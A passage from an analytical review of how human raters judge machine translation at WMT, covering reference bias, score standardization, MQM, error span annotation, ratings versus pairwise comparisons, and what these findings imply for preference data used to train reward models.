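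Ma and colleagues also argued that ordinary differences between raters could explain the gap of 0.76 between the highest and lowest group averages, since individuals given the same reference differed by up to 0.97. This comparison overstates how much rater differences can explain, because each group average pools five people and should vary less than individual scores do. Judging by the spread within the groups, chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest of the four averages about 0.3 apart.

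The reference therefore probably affected the scores, but the averages do not show that raters rewarded resemblance to it. Raters gave the highest scores when shown the reference that the outputs resembled least, as measured by BLEU. A reference harms a ranking when it favors one system's wording over another's, but does little harm if it makes raters harsher toward every system.

Ma and colleagues tested for that kind of bias in a new experiment. Professional translators corrected each machine translation using the source, without seeing the reference. Paid workers then scored the original output twice by direct assessment, once against the ordinary reference and once against the corrected version. The corrected version differs from the output only where the translator found something wrong, so scoring against it should not penalize unusual wording. The researchers averaged at least 15 scores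 per translation.

| Translations | Correlation between the two sets of scores | Correlation of BLEU with the scores against corrected versions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Chinese–English | 0.885 | 0.399 |
| 70 English–Spanish | 0.854 | 0.588 |

The correlations between the two sets of human scores are nearly as high as they could be, since two averages of 15 scores correlated at only 0.91 in the earlier Spanish–English experiment, even when the reference stayed the same. In each language pair, one translation stood out for scoring much lower against the ordinary reference. The Chinese–English reference was wrong. In the English–Spanish case, the machine and the human translator both translated "a straightforward man" correctly, but one meant a simple man and the other a sincere one.

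This is better evidence than the kappas, and it suggests that reference bias was small for these translations. But the outputs varied widely in quality, and a bias too small to show up across that range could still reorder systems of nearly equal quality. WMT partly avoided the issue by having raters score translations against the source instead of a reference. It tried this in 2018 and adopted it in 2019 for translation out of English, while raters of translations into English continued to use references. Scoring against the source also let WMT enter a human translation as a competitor.

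### When raters see different systems

Standardization depends on raters seeing translations of similar quality, as they did when every batch included all the systems. In 2019, WMT began showing raters whole documents so that they could judge each sentence in context. The software pooled every system's translation of every document and drew documents from the pool at random, up to a total of 70 sentences. Documents often had more than ten sentences and there were often more than ten systems, so a batch of 100 sentences could not include every system.

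Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, showed that standardizing raters' scores brought back the old problem of unequal opponents. In her first example, four sentences are scored 25, 50, 50 and 75, and a raw score of 50 becomes a standardized score of 0. If a very poor translation replaces one of the 50s, so that the scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75, the same 50 becomes 0.39. In a batch scored 25, 50, 75 and 100, it becomes −0.39.

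Such shifts can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose system A is ten points better than system B, and two equally strict raters judge them. The first rater sees A beside a human translation, while the second sees B beside a very weak system.

| Batch | Raw scores of the system | Raw scores of its companion | Batch mean | Standard deviation | System's average standardized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
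| A with a human translation | 60, 70 | 90, 100 | 80 | 18.3 | −0.82 |
| B with a weak system | 50, 60 | 20, 30 | 40 | 18.3 | +0.82 |

B now appears far better than A because the formula treats the first rater as lenient and the second as harsh, even though they used the scale the same way but rated different translations.

Real batches contained more systems, and the imbalance partly evened out over many batches. In the 2019 English–Lithuanian task, the systems online-A and MSRA-MASS-c each appeared in 44 batches. Online-A shared 19 of them with the human translation, and MSRA-MASS-c shared 29. The human translation had the highest average score, so MSRA-MASS-c was more often at a disadvantage. The annotation tool for translation out of English worsened the imbalance because it identified batches instead of people, so WMT standardized each batch separately even when one person had completed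 several.

If standardization corrected only for differences between raters, deleting one system's scores would leave the order of the others unchanged. Knowles tested this on the rankings from 2018 to 2020. The table shows how many language pairs had a change in ranking, for batches of separate sentences and for batches of whole documents.

| Scores deleted | Separate sentences: order changed | Separate sentences: clusters changed | Documents: order changed | Documents: clusters changed |
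|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations and references | 4 of 21 | 1 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 3 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 | 17 of 25 | 10 of 25 |

Deleting scores also leaves less data, which could make a ranking less stable. So Knowles ran a second test that kept all the scores but divided those of the human translations by between 1.25 and 10. The document rankings were again the less stable ones. In the 2020 English–German task, AFRL was slightly but not significantly ahead of PROMT_NMT. Without any change to either system's own scores, dividing the human translations' scores by 1.25 made AFRL significantly better, and dividing them by 2 made PROMT_NMT significantly better.

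Most of the changes were small, such as two close systems swapping places, but some affected the published winner. VolcTrans won the 2020 Chinese–English task by a significant margin, but it lost that clear lead when Knowles lowered the human translation's scores.

Raters also judged systems on different documents, some of which were hard for nearly every system. A system assigned harder documents could therefore rank lower, whether WMT used raw or standardized scores. Knowles suggested scoring all systems on the same documents. She also proposed having every rater complete the same calibration batch, to show how strict each one was. Raters might not be equally strict on batches with a different mix of material, so she recommended testing the idea first.

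### Professional translators mark the errors

Even with perfectly balanced batches, raters might miss the errors that matter. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-evaluate ten sets of translations from each of two WMT 2020 tasks, English–German and Chinese–English. Humans produced some of the sets, and the leading systems produced most of the rest.

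The raters used a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They read each translation in the context of its document, highlighted up to five errors per segment (usually a sentence), and gave each error a category and a severity. The researchers calculated scores by adding up penalties for these errors, instead of asking raters to choose a score.

| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
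| Major error, such as a mistranslation that changes the meaning | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |

Each major error adds 5 points to a segment's score and each minor error adds 1, so a segment with one major and two minor errors scores 7. Lower scores are better. The choice of 5 made little difference to the result, since counting only major errors gave almost the same order of systems.

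Six professionals worked on each language pair, and three of them judged each segment. Each rater marked all ten versions of their assigned documents, which avoids the imbalance that Knowles described. For comparison, crowd workers and a separate group of professionals scored the translations from 0 to 6, with the source on the screen. The table gives the English–German results, with ranks for the scoring methods and the average penalty per segment for MQM.

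| Translation | WMT rank | Crowd workers' rank | Professionals' rank | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human-A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human-P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2.25 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 2.33 |
| Tencent_Translation | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2.35 |
| Huoshan_Translate | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2.45 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 2.48 |
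| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 2.99 |

Human-P is a human translation that linguists paraphrased as much as they could. WMT's raters ranked it last, while both groups of professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Reference bias can't explain its low rank, because WMT's English–German raters judged translations against the source. Freitag and colleagues think less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

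For Chinese–English, WMT scored only one human translation, and its raters ranked it below all eight machine translations in the comparison. Under MQM, the same translation ranked above all eight, with a penalty of 3.62 against 5.03 for the best machine translation. WMT's raters had compared it with another human translation of the same text, so reference bias may have contributed to its low rank. But crowd workers who saw the source also ranked it below several machine translations.

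Freitag and colleagues reported a low correlation between WMT's scores and MQM for English–German, and a negative one for Chinese–English. Calculated from the published averages, the Chinese–English correlation is about −0.7 with the human translation included and about +0.3 without it. Counting the pairs that each method ordered the same way as MQM gives a clearer picture.

| Method | English–German pairs in MQM order | Chinese–English pairs in MQM order |
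|---|---|---|
| WMT | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45, and one tie |

Professionals who gave a simple score ranked the systems almost exactly as professionals who marked errors did, so expertise seems to have affected the ranking more than error marking did. For English–German, however, crowd workers came much closer to MQM than WMT's mix of researchers and translators did. This may be because the crowd workers scored every segment of every translation, whereas WMT had only 0.47 usable ratings per segment and judged different documents for different systems. Some of WMT's disagreement with the professionals may have come from the sampling Knowles criticized.

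Even where the crowd workers got the order right, they saw much smaller differences than the professionals did. They scored the best English–German human translation 0.20 points above the best machine translation, while the professionals scored it 1.21 points higher on the same scale. The MQM marks suggest that the crowd workers overlooked mistranslations, for which machine translations received more than four times the penalty of human ones. A fluent mistranslation is easy to miss without reading the source carefully. Direct assessment's checks would not catch such oversights, because raters can pass them while all missing the same mistranslation.

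This comparison was harder than the one in 2016, when direct assessment matched the official rankings almost perfectly. The 2016 rankings covered all the competing systems, including some very poor ones, whereas most of the systems in the new study were among the best. As systems improve, more of the important comparisons are between systems of similar quality, so errors that once made little difference can determine which system ranks first.

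MQM ratings are also inconsistent. In Chinese–English, the six raters scored similar amounts of output from every system, yet their average penalties ranged from 3.50 to 6.27. The two groups of professionals also agreed much less about individual segments than about systems. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a campaign would need about 950 ratings per system for English–German and 3,700 for Chinese–English to closely reproduce MQM's system ranking.

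### From labeled scales to error spans

WMT first tried to improve direct assessment in 2022, when it began labeling the raters' 0-to-100 slider with descriptions of different levels of quality. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues say in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) that the labels raised agreement between raters, but they give no figure. They still considered the scores too noisy, and MQM too slow and too dependent on trained specialists.

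Their alternative, error span annotation (ESA), combines the two methods. Raters highlight each error and mark it as minor or major, without assigning a category. They then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible. This lets them count a mistake that affects several words as one problem, whereas an automatic sum of penalties might count it more than once.

Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English–German translations from 2023, covering 12 systems and a human reference. Eight bilingual raters and a separate group of ten translators used ESA, and ten experienced specialists used MQM. Two months later, the researchers asked raters to repeat their work. The table shows agreement on individual segments. Kendall's tau-c measures how similarly two sets of scores order the segments. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the relationship between the two sets fits a straight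 line.

| Measure | ESA, same rater | MQM, same rater | ESA, different raters | MQM, different raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau-c | 0.149 | 0.207 | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.403 | 0.189 | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Found an error in the same segment | 69.6% | 61.9% | 66.6% | 40.1% |

Kocmi and colleagues conclude that ESA beats MQM on every measure, but the first row shows that it does not on raters' agreement with themselves. ESA raters also appear to agree more with other people than with their own earlier scores, which is odd and suggests that these figures are imprecise. None of the figures can be compared with WMT's old kappas.

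The comparison between different raters also favors ESA, because both ESA groups used the same interface. For MQM, the researchers compared their own specialists with WMT's, who had used another tool, seen the documents in a different order and marked 3.37 errors per segment, compared with 0.53 for the researchers' specialists. The researchers also did not repeat the labeled slider, so the experiment cannot show whether ESA improved agreement over the method it was meant to replace.

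The evidence that ESA ranks systems well is stronger. ESA and the new MQM run each ordered 94.9% of system pairs the same way as WMT's MQM scores, and the labeled slider matched fewer. Raters' median times per segment averaged 34 seconds with ESA and 49 with MQM. Agreement on individual errors remained poor, even among specialists. When MQM raters repeated their work, they marked an overlapping error in only 29% of cases.

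WMT now mostly uses ESA. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional raters used it for all the human-evaluated language pairs except English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, where they used MQM. For the 2026 campaign, WMT (2026) announced a contrastive form of ESA, in which raters mark errors in competing translations side by side.

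In 2025, human translations reached the top cluster in only six of 15 language pairs. Four years earlier, Freitag and colleagues had treated a low rank for human translations as a sign of poor evaluation, because professionals clearly preferred them. That inference is less safe now, because the 2025 raters were professionals and the best machines had improved. A low rank for a human translation may mean that the machines were better, the human translation was weak or the raters missed something.

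### Human agreement as a yardstick for automatic metrics

WMT's ranking of automatic metrics depends on which human scores it compares them with. When Freitag and colleagues replaced WMT's direct assessment scores with MQM scores from professionals, the order of the metrics changed completely. Most metrics matched the professionals' ranking of the translation systems better than WMT's raters did.

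Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, made this comparison systematic. They took one set of MQM ratings as the correct answers, then graded other human ratings of the same translations as if they came from automatic metrics. No rater contributed to more than one set, because raters graded partly against their own ratings would have looked too accurate.

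The table shows how often each source ranked two translations of the same segment in the same order as the standard, counting ties. Where there were several sets of human ratings of one kind, the table gives the highest agreement among them.

| Test set | Other MQM raters | Human scores by a simpler method | A leading metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | 58.9% | 49.4% (0 to 6) | 51.7% (BLEURT-20) |
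| 2022 English–German | 61.1% | 46.0% (labeled slider) | 59.3% (MetricX-23-XXL) |
| 2023 English–German | 58.4% | 49.7% (ESA) | 62.5% (MetricX-23-QE-XXL) |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 52.9% | 39.4% (labeled slider) | 54.6% (XCOMET-Ensemble) |
| 2024 English–Spanish | – | 63.8% (ESA) | 69.2% (MetricX-24-Hybrid) |

In 2020 and 2022, at least one other set of MQM ratings beat these metrics. From 2023 on, the metrics did better than the humans. The first column also shows that professionals using the most detailed method available order two translations of a segment the same way only 53% to 61% of the time. WMT10's raters gave the same outcome in 66% of comparisons, but their task was easier because the outputs included the human reference and differed more in quality.

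Agreement on whole systems was much higher. Proietti and colleagues used a measure that gives more credit when two sources are similarly confident about which system is better. Other MQM raters scored 93% to 94% on this measure for the 2022 English–German data, while the labeled slider scored only 67%. The slider scored 91% on the 2023 English–German data, about the same as ESA, so neither method was reliably better.

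Proietti and colleagues do not claim that metrics now judge translations as well as people do. Their measure for individual segments seems to favor metrics, which give continuous scores, over people, who give whole numbers. The 2023 English–German comparison also uses only 145 segments. The test sets may be too easy as well. In 2024, a metric that used only the translation, with no way to check it against the source, ranked systems about as well as the human ESA scores did.

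A more basic problem is that the standard reflects the habits of the particular raters who set it. A metric that learns those habits can match their ratings better than an equally skilled person who weighs errors differently, without being a better judge of translation. The 2025 campaign shows why WMT still needs human raters. Automatic scores ranked the Shy-hunyuan-MT system first in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably below the best systems.

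## Do people agree more when they compare or when they score?

In WMT's 2007 evaluation, people agreed more when they ranked translations than when they scored them on a five-point scale. Ten years later, WMT replaced ranking with scores on a slider, but it changed too much else at the same time for the switch to show which format people use more consistently. A fair comparison requires the same people to judge the same outputs both ways.

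### Three methods, the same translators

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, came close to such a test. They took news translations from WMT's 2023 campaign and chose five pairs of systems of similar quality for each of two language pairs. Professional translators judged the outputs in three ways:

- In single-output MQM, they marked the errors in one translation at a time.
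- In side-by-side MQM, they marked the errors in two systems' translations of the same text, with both on the screen.
- In side-by-side ranking, they marked nothing and only chose a verdict on a five-step scale, with "about the same" in the middle.

The same three raters judged each translation under all three methods. To measure agreement, the researchers recorded whether each rater favored the first translation, favored the second or tied them. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa.

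| Method | Alpha, Chinese–English | Alpha, English–German | Time per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-output MQM | 0.218 | 0.235 | – |
| Side-by-side MQM | 0.251 | 0.359 | About 20% more |
| Side-by-side ranking | 0.238 | 0.240 | About 60% less |

Raters agreed more with both side-by-side methods than when judging one output at a time, but the gains for ranking were only 0.020 and 0.006. The one sizable gain, 0.125, came from marking errors side by side in English–German. Song and colleagues say that the side-by-side methods did not significantly raise agreement among their expert raters. The raters also did the single-output task in 2023 and the other two in 2024, when they had another year's practice and had already judged the same translations once. For Chinese–English, the researchers left out every segment that one unusual rater had judged, which reduced the data from 377 segments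 to 220.

The effect on how raters marked errors was much larger. Two systems often make the same mistake, and a consistent rater should mark it in both translations. When raters worked on one translation at a time, they did this for only 27% of shared errors in Chinese–English and 45% in English–German. When they saw the translations side by side, the figures rose to 68% and 79%. They also marked more major accuracy errors in Chinese–English, 3,027 compared with 2,120. They had previously filed some of these under style or terminology, but a check of 50 segments from one system found many that they hadn't marked the first time.

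The choice of method hardly affected which system came out ahead. All three methods gave the same winner in every Chinese–English pair and in four of the five English–German pairs. In the fifth, both kinds of MQM put ONLINE-A significantly ahead of ONLINE-Y, while ranking put ONLINE-Y ahead by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Raters called these two systems' translations equal in 37% of ranking judgments, compared with 17% under single-output MQM.

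In Song and colleagues' significance tests, ranking separated eight of the ten pairs of systems at the 0.05 threshold, and each kind of MQM separated six. These results don't clearly support their conclusion that ranking, though efficient, is too coarse to detect subtle differences.

The method mattered a great deal for individual segments. Single-output MQM and side-by-side ranking ordered a segment's two translations the same way only 57% of the time in Chinese–English and 54% in English–German, even though the same people did both tasks. Some of this disagreement is ordinary inconsistency, since raters also change their answers when they repeat a task.

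### Personal scales and lost differences

A simple model shows what each format keeps and what it loses. Suppose a rater's score for an output is

score = a + b × quality + error

where a is how lenient the rater is, b is how widely they spread their scores, and the error is whatever they would do differently on another day. If the same rater scores two outputs, a cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A comparison keeps only the sign of the difference, so b drops out as well.

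For example, a strict rater might score three responses 40, 35 and 10, while a lenient one scores them 90, 85 and 60. Their scores differ by 50 points on every response because they use the scale differently, but they agree on all three comparisons. Both sets of scores also show that the third response is far behind the other two, which the comparisons don't show.

Comparisons don't remove all personal differences. Raters still differ in what they count as quality and in how readily they name a winner, as the six who compared CU-BOJAR with CU-TECTO did.

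Song and colleagues turned each rater's MQM scores into an ordering before calculating agreement, so a rater's leniency didn't affect the results under any of the three methods. Any gain from the side-by-side methods must have another source, and the figures on shared errors suggest that raters treat the same mistake more consistently when they see both translations. A rater who catches a mistake in one translation but overlooks it in the other records a difference that doesn't exist. With both translations in view, the rater is more likely to catch it twice or miss it twice, and in either case it doesn't affect the ordering.

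Large sets of comparisons can recover some of the lost information about size. Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a reward r and assumes that raters prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability

P(1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If 73% of raters prefer response 1, the model scores it one point higher than response 2, and if 95% do, about three points higher. This works only because raters disagree. If everyone always picked the better response, the split would be 100% to 0% whether that response was slightly better or much better. Estimating these percentages also takes several judgments of the same pair, or of similar pairs.

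Standardizing scores keeps the relative sizes of the differences between them and tries to remove each rater's own way of using the scale, but it goes wrong when raters see different mixes of systems. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, avoid this problem with a shared calibration set, as Knowles had also proposed. Every rater scores the same 1,000 extra items, whose quality earlier raters had agreed on. If the agreed average for the set is 3.0 and a rater gives it 3.2, the researchers subtract 0.2 from all that rater's other scores. This corrects for a rater's leniency but not for how widely the rater spreads scores, and scoring the extra items adds a lot of work.

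Licht and colleagues also found that a better-defined scale can raise agreement without asking raters to compare translations. They replaced a general five-point quality scale with one that uses examples and defines each level by how much meaning the two sentences share. Average kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.55. The new scale had only four levels in that test, which may have helped, but the gain is much larger than the one Song and colleagues got from ranking.

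### When averages and win rates mislead

In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) object to averaging raters' scores and calling the system with the highest average the best. They treat a score as an estimate of how much a rater values a text. On a five-point scale, the average can fail to reflect what raters prefer, even with a single, perfectly consistent rater.

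Averaging scores treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but raters may not. Standardizing doesn't help, because it shifts and stretches the whole scale without changing the relative size of its steps. Even with equal steps, rounding can reverse the result. Suppose a rater who rounds fractions up to the next whole number values system X's two texts at 2.0 and 3.0, and system Y's two texts at 2.1 each. Rounding leaves X's average at 2.5 but raises Y's from 2.1 to 3, which puts Y ahead.

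| System | True values | Average value | Ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0 and 3.0 | 2.5 | 2 and 3 | 2.5 |
| Y | 2.1 and 2.1 | 2.1 | 3 and 3 | 3.0 |

A rater can prefer X even though Y has the higher average, but only when the systems' true averages are less than one point apart, which is common on a five-point scale. A slider with 100 positions makes the problem negligible.

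Averaging over several raters raises another difficulty, because a rater who uses the whole scale has more influence than one who stays between 90 and 100. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a proof by Boutilier that averaging is safe if all raters agree on the best and worst possible outputs and on the score for each. They argue that standardized scores don't guarantee this, and recommend showing raters an example of each extreme. They say WMT's method since 2017 follows much of their advice, since it uses a slider and a reference translation. But a reference marks only the top of the scale, and WMT later removed it for translation out of English. For a story or a chatbot's reply, there may be no single best output to show.

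Comparisons have a corresponding weakness. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that people may reject a system that wins most comparisons if it sometimes fails catastrophically. Suppose X scores 80 on 90 prompts and 0 on ten others, while Y scores 75 on all 100. X wins 90% of the comparisons but averages only 72. The win rate counts each zero the same as a narrow loss. The average reflects the zeros better, but it can also understate the problem, because a few offensive replies may make a system unusable whatever its other scores.

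Their alternative is to show raters a sample of outputs from two systems and ask how likely they would be to prefer one system to the other. They tested it on stories by four sizes of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and on stories by people. They expected raters to prefer each model to the next smaller one, to prefer human stories to the smallest model's, and to see no difference between human stories and the largest model's. The new method confirmed all five expectations. Averaging five-point ratings confirmed two, and placed the human stories significantly below the largest model's. The expectations are plausible, but they are still assumptions. The experiment compared the new method only with a five-point scale, so it can't show whether a slider or ordinary pairwise comparisons would have done as badly.

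### Which is better for training?

The question began to matter for training when researchers started using human judgments to improve translation systems as well as rank them. An early attempt to improve an online shop's translations using 148,000 user ratings on a five-star scale had failed, and the researchers suspected that the ratings were too unreliable. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, therefore tested whether people judged translations more reliably by comparing them or by scoring them.

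Sixteen university students rated 800 German–English translations of TED talks one at a time from 1 to 5. Fourteen others saw the same translations in 400 pairs and, for each pair, chose one or declared no preference. Neither group saw a reference translation. The table gives the agreement between raters, measured by alpha.

| Judgments included | Five-point ratings | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
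| All, unadjusted | 0.231 | 0.239 |
| All, standardized by rater | 0.282 | – |
| Only the most self-consistent raters | 0.506 (8 of 16) | 0.391 (5 of 14) |
| Without the most disputed translations | 0.324 | 0.352 |

Before any processing, raters agreed with each other about equally in the two formats. Standardizing the ratings then raised agreement on them, as expected if raters use the scale differently, but the comparisons had no equivalent correction. Raters agreed with themselves somewhat more when comparing (0.509) than when rating (0.401), but with so few raters the difference was not significant.

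The large lead for ratings in the third row depends on which filter is used. Removing inconsistent raters favored the ratings, while removing disputed translations favored the comparisons. The columns are also not fully comparable, because alpha gave partial credit for near misses on the five-point scale. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), a later account of this work, gives only the filtered figures, 0.51 and 0.39, as evidence that people rate more reliably than they compare, a claim the unfiltered figures don't support.

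Kreutzer and colleagues next trained reward models on each kind of feedback and used the models to train a translation system, which started with a BLEU score of 27.0. As a check, they repeated the process with simulated feedback calculated from reference translations. They tested the reward models by correlating their scores with TER, an automatic count of the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference. Good translations need few edits, so a more negative correlation is better.

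| Feedback | Correlation with TER, ratings | Correlation with TER, comparisons | BLEU, ratings | BLEU, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | −0.257 | −0.131 | 28.2 | 27.8 |
| Human | −0.219 | −0.131 | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| Human, consistent raters only | −0.234 | −0.126 | 28.1 | – |

The system trained on ratings was better than the one trained on comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues connect this with the ratings' reliability, but ratings had the same advantage when the feedback was simulated and no rater could be inconsistent (first row). Keeping only the consistent raters also raised agreement on the ratings from 0.28 to 0.51 without improving the resulting system (last row). The advantage more likely comes from the amount of information, since ratings gave the reward model a number for each of 800 translations, while comparisons gave it only 400 pairs.

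The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It used a small dataset and a now-obsolete type of translation model, and later work on language models found a much smaller difference between the two kinds of feedback.

### Do ratings and rankings of model responses contradict each other?

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen paid workers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the responses in each pair. Four workers judged each item. The researchers combined three of the four judgments and checked whether the ratings implied the same outcome as the comparisons.

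| Outcome from ratings (down) / from comparisons (across) | Equal | Response 1 better | Response 2 better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same outcome for only 41% of the pairs, which Bansal and colleagues call an inconsistency problem. Chance alone would produce a match for about 33%, so kappa is 0.11. But most of the mismatches involve a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The formats produced opposite winners for 14% of the pairs, about a third of those for which both produced a winner.

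Different people did the two tasks, so it is also unclear how much of the mismatch comes from the format. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within the comparison task, giving half credit if only one side called a tie. On that measure, a single worker agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time, so two groups using different formats disagreed about as much as people using the same one. Combined judgments from three workers should be steadier than a single worker's, so the format probably had some effect, but the headline figure greatly overstates it.

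The researchers ran the same test on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an AI model, which removes the difference between groups of people. Its ratings and comparisons disagreed in 58% of about 42,000 cases, though only 9% were outright reversals. It gave most responses a 5 or a 6, so many of its ratings tied.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. When people compared the responses with those of a stronger model, Alpaca alone won 33.9% of the time, the rating-trained version won 39.2%, and the comparison-trained version won 45.1%. When people rated the responses instead, the rating-trained version improved on Alpaca by 5.0 points and the comparison-trained version by 4.3. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each system does better when it is evaluated in the format it was trained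 on. The comparison results fit that claim, but the 0.7-point difference in the ratings, over 553 prompts, is well within chance.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had the same people score and compare responses. Each rater first scored two responses to a prompt on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose one as slightly better, better or much better. Raters could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses. Usually three to five people judged each pair.

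Here the two formats agreed closely. The difference in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength and direction of the preference. Bansal and colleagues found near-chance agreement, but the design here made consistency easier because raters compared two responses they had just scored. The comparisons also captured differences too small for a five-point scale to record. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

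Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.878 for their preferences and 0.791 for the earlier helpfulness scores. The raw preferences had a kappa of only 0.489. The researchers then kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped the pairs on which even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Removing disagreements was bound to raise agreement, so the higher figure is not evidence that people agree more when they compare.

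The comparison of reward models is more informative because they all started from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The test, RewardBench, has 2,985 tasks, and in each the reward model must give the better of two responses the higher score.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
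| Ratings, then preferences by direction only | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Preferences that recorded only which option was better did worse than the ratings. Weighting them by strength, so that a "much better" counted three times as much as a "slightly better", removed most of the gap, and the remaining 0.3 points are too few to matter on a test of this size. The model of scores and comparisons predicts this result, because comparisons lose the size of the difference and strength labels restore some of it. The labels also reintroduce some of the variation in how raters use a scale, since one rater's "much better" may be another's "better", but here they helped more than they hurt. The best result in the table came from training on the ratings first and then on the weighted preferences, which suggests that each format captured information the other missed.

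## Does the WMT experience apply to preference data for language models?

In both WMT's rankings and preference data for language models, people compare whole outputs with little guidance on what makes one better, and they agree only modestly. *Remedy* (2025) even used WMT's human judgments to train a reward model for evaluating translations.

MultiPref, a public preference dataset, resembles the WMT rankings. It contains about 10,500 pairs of responses, mostly to open-ended requests from real users. Its 227 raters include ordinary annotators and subject experts, much as WMT used both paid workers and researchers in 2013. Four raters judged each pair, saying which response they preferred, if either, and whether the preference was slight or significant.

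*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, the dataset that Wang and colleagues extended with comparisons. The HelpSteer2 figure is much lower than those Wang and colleagues reported, partly because it includes pairs that the dataset's creators had excluded for high disagreement. These kappas are weighted, so they are not directly comparable with WMT's.

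### Many judgments per system, few per response

In 2013, WMT collected about 103,000 comparisons to rank 12 English–Czech systems, or more than 1,500 for each pair of systems. With that many, random errors largely cancel out. MultiPref has only four judgments for each pair of responses, which is unusually many for a preference dataset. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that very few public datasets have more than one judgment per pair.

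A reward model can still average out errors indirectly. It calculates every score from the text of the prompt and response using the same parameters, so a label for one pair also affects the scores of similar pairs. If raters usually prefer working code to broken code, a few wrong labels among thousands of such pairs will do little harm. Wrong labels do more harm on unusual requests, where the model has few similar pairs to learn from.

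### Requests with no single best answer

A translation rater can check the output against a source text, yet *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) still found low agreement between raters and called the task highly subjective. An open-ended request often leaves even more to interpretation. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, and two responses interpret the request in different but reasonable ways. One introduces itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input.

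Zhang and colleagues call a pair disputed if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was significant. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs are disputed, and in HelpSteer2, 24% are. The researchers read samples of these pairs and classified the likely causes of disagreement. The table lists the most common causes, and a pair can have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
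|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

They conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes and few come from rater error. The classification shows that raters had a reason to differ, but not that each rater held a stable preference. Someone torn between a brief answer and a detailed one might choose differently the next day. This kind of inconsistency seems to have caused most of the disagreement at WMT10.

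*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels may not reflect a preference at all. A rater asked to score a routine greeting has to give an answer, even with no opinion about it. Raters may also interpret the criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could give the same answers every time and still disagree with each other, so a test of self-consistency would miss the problem.

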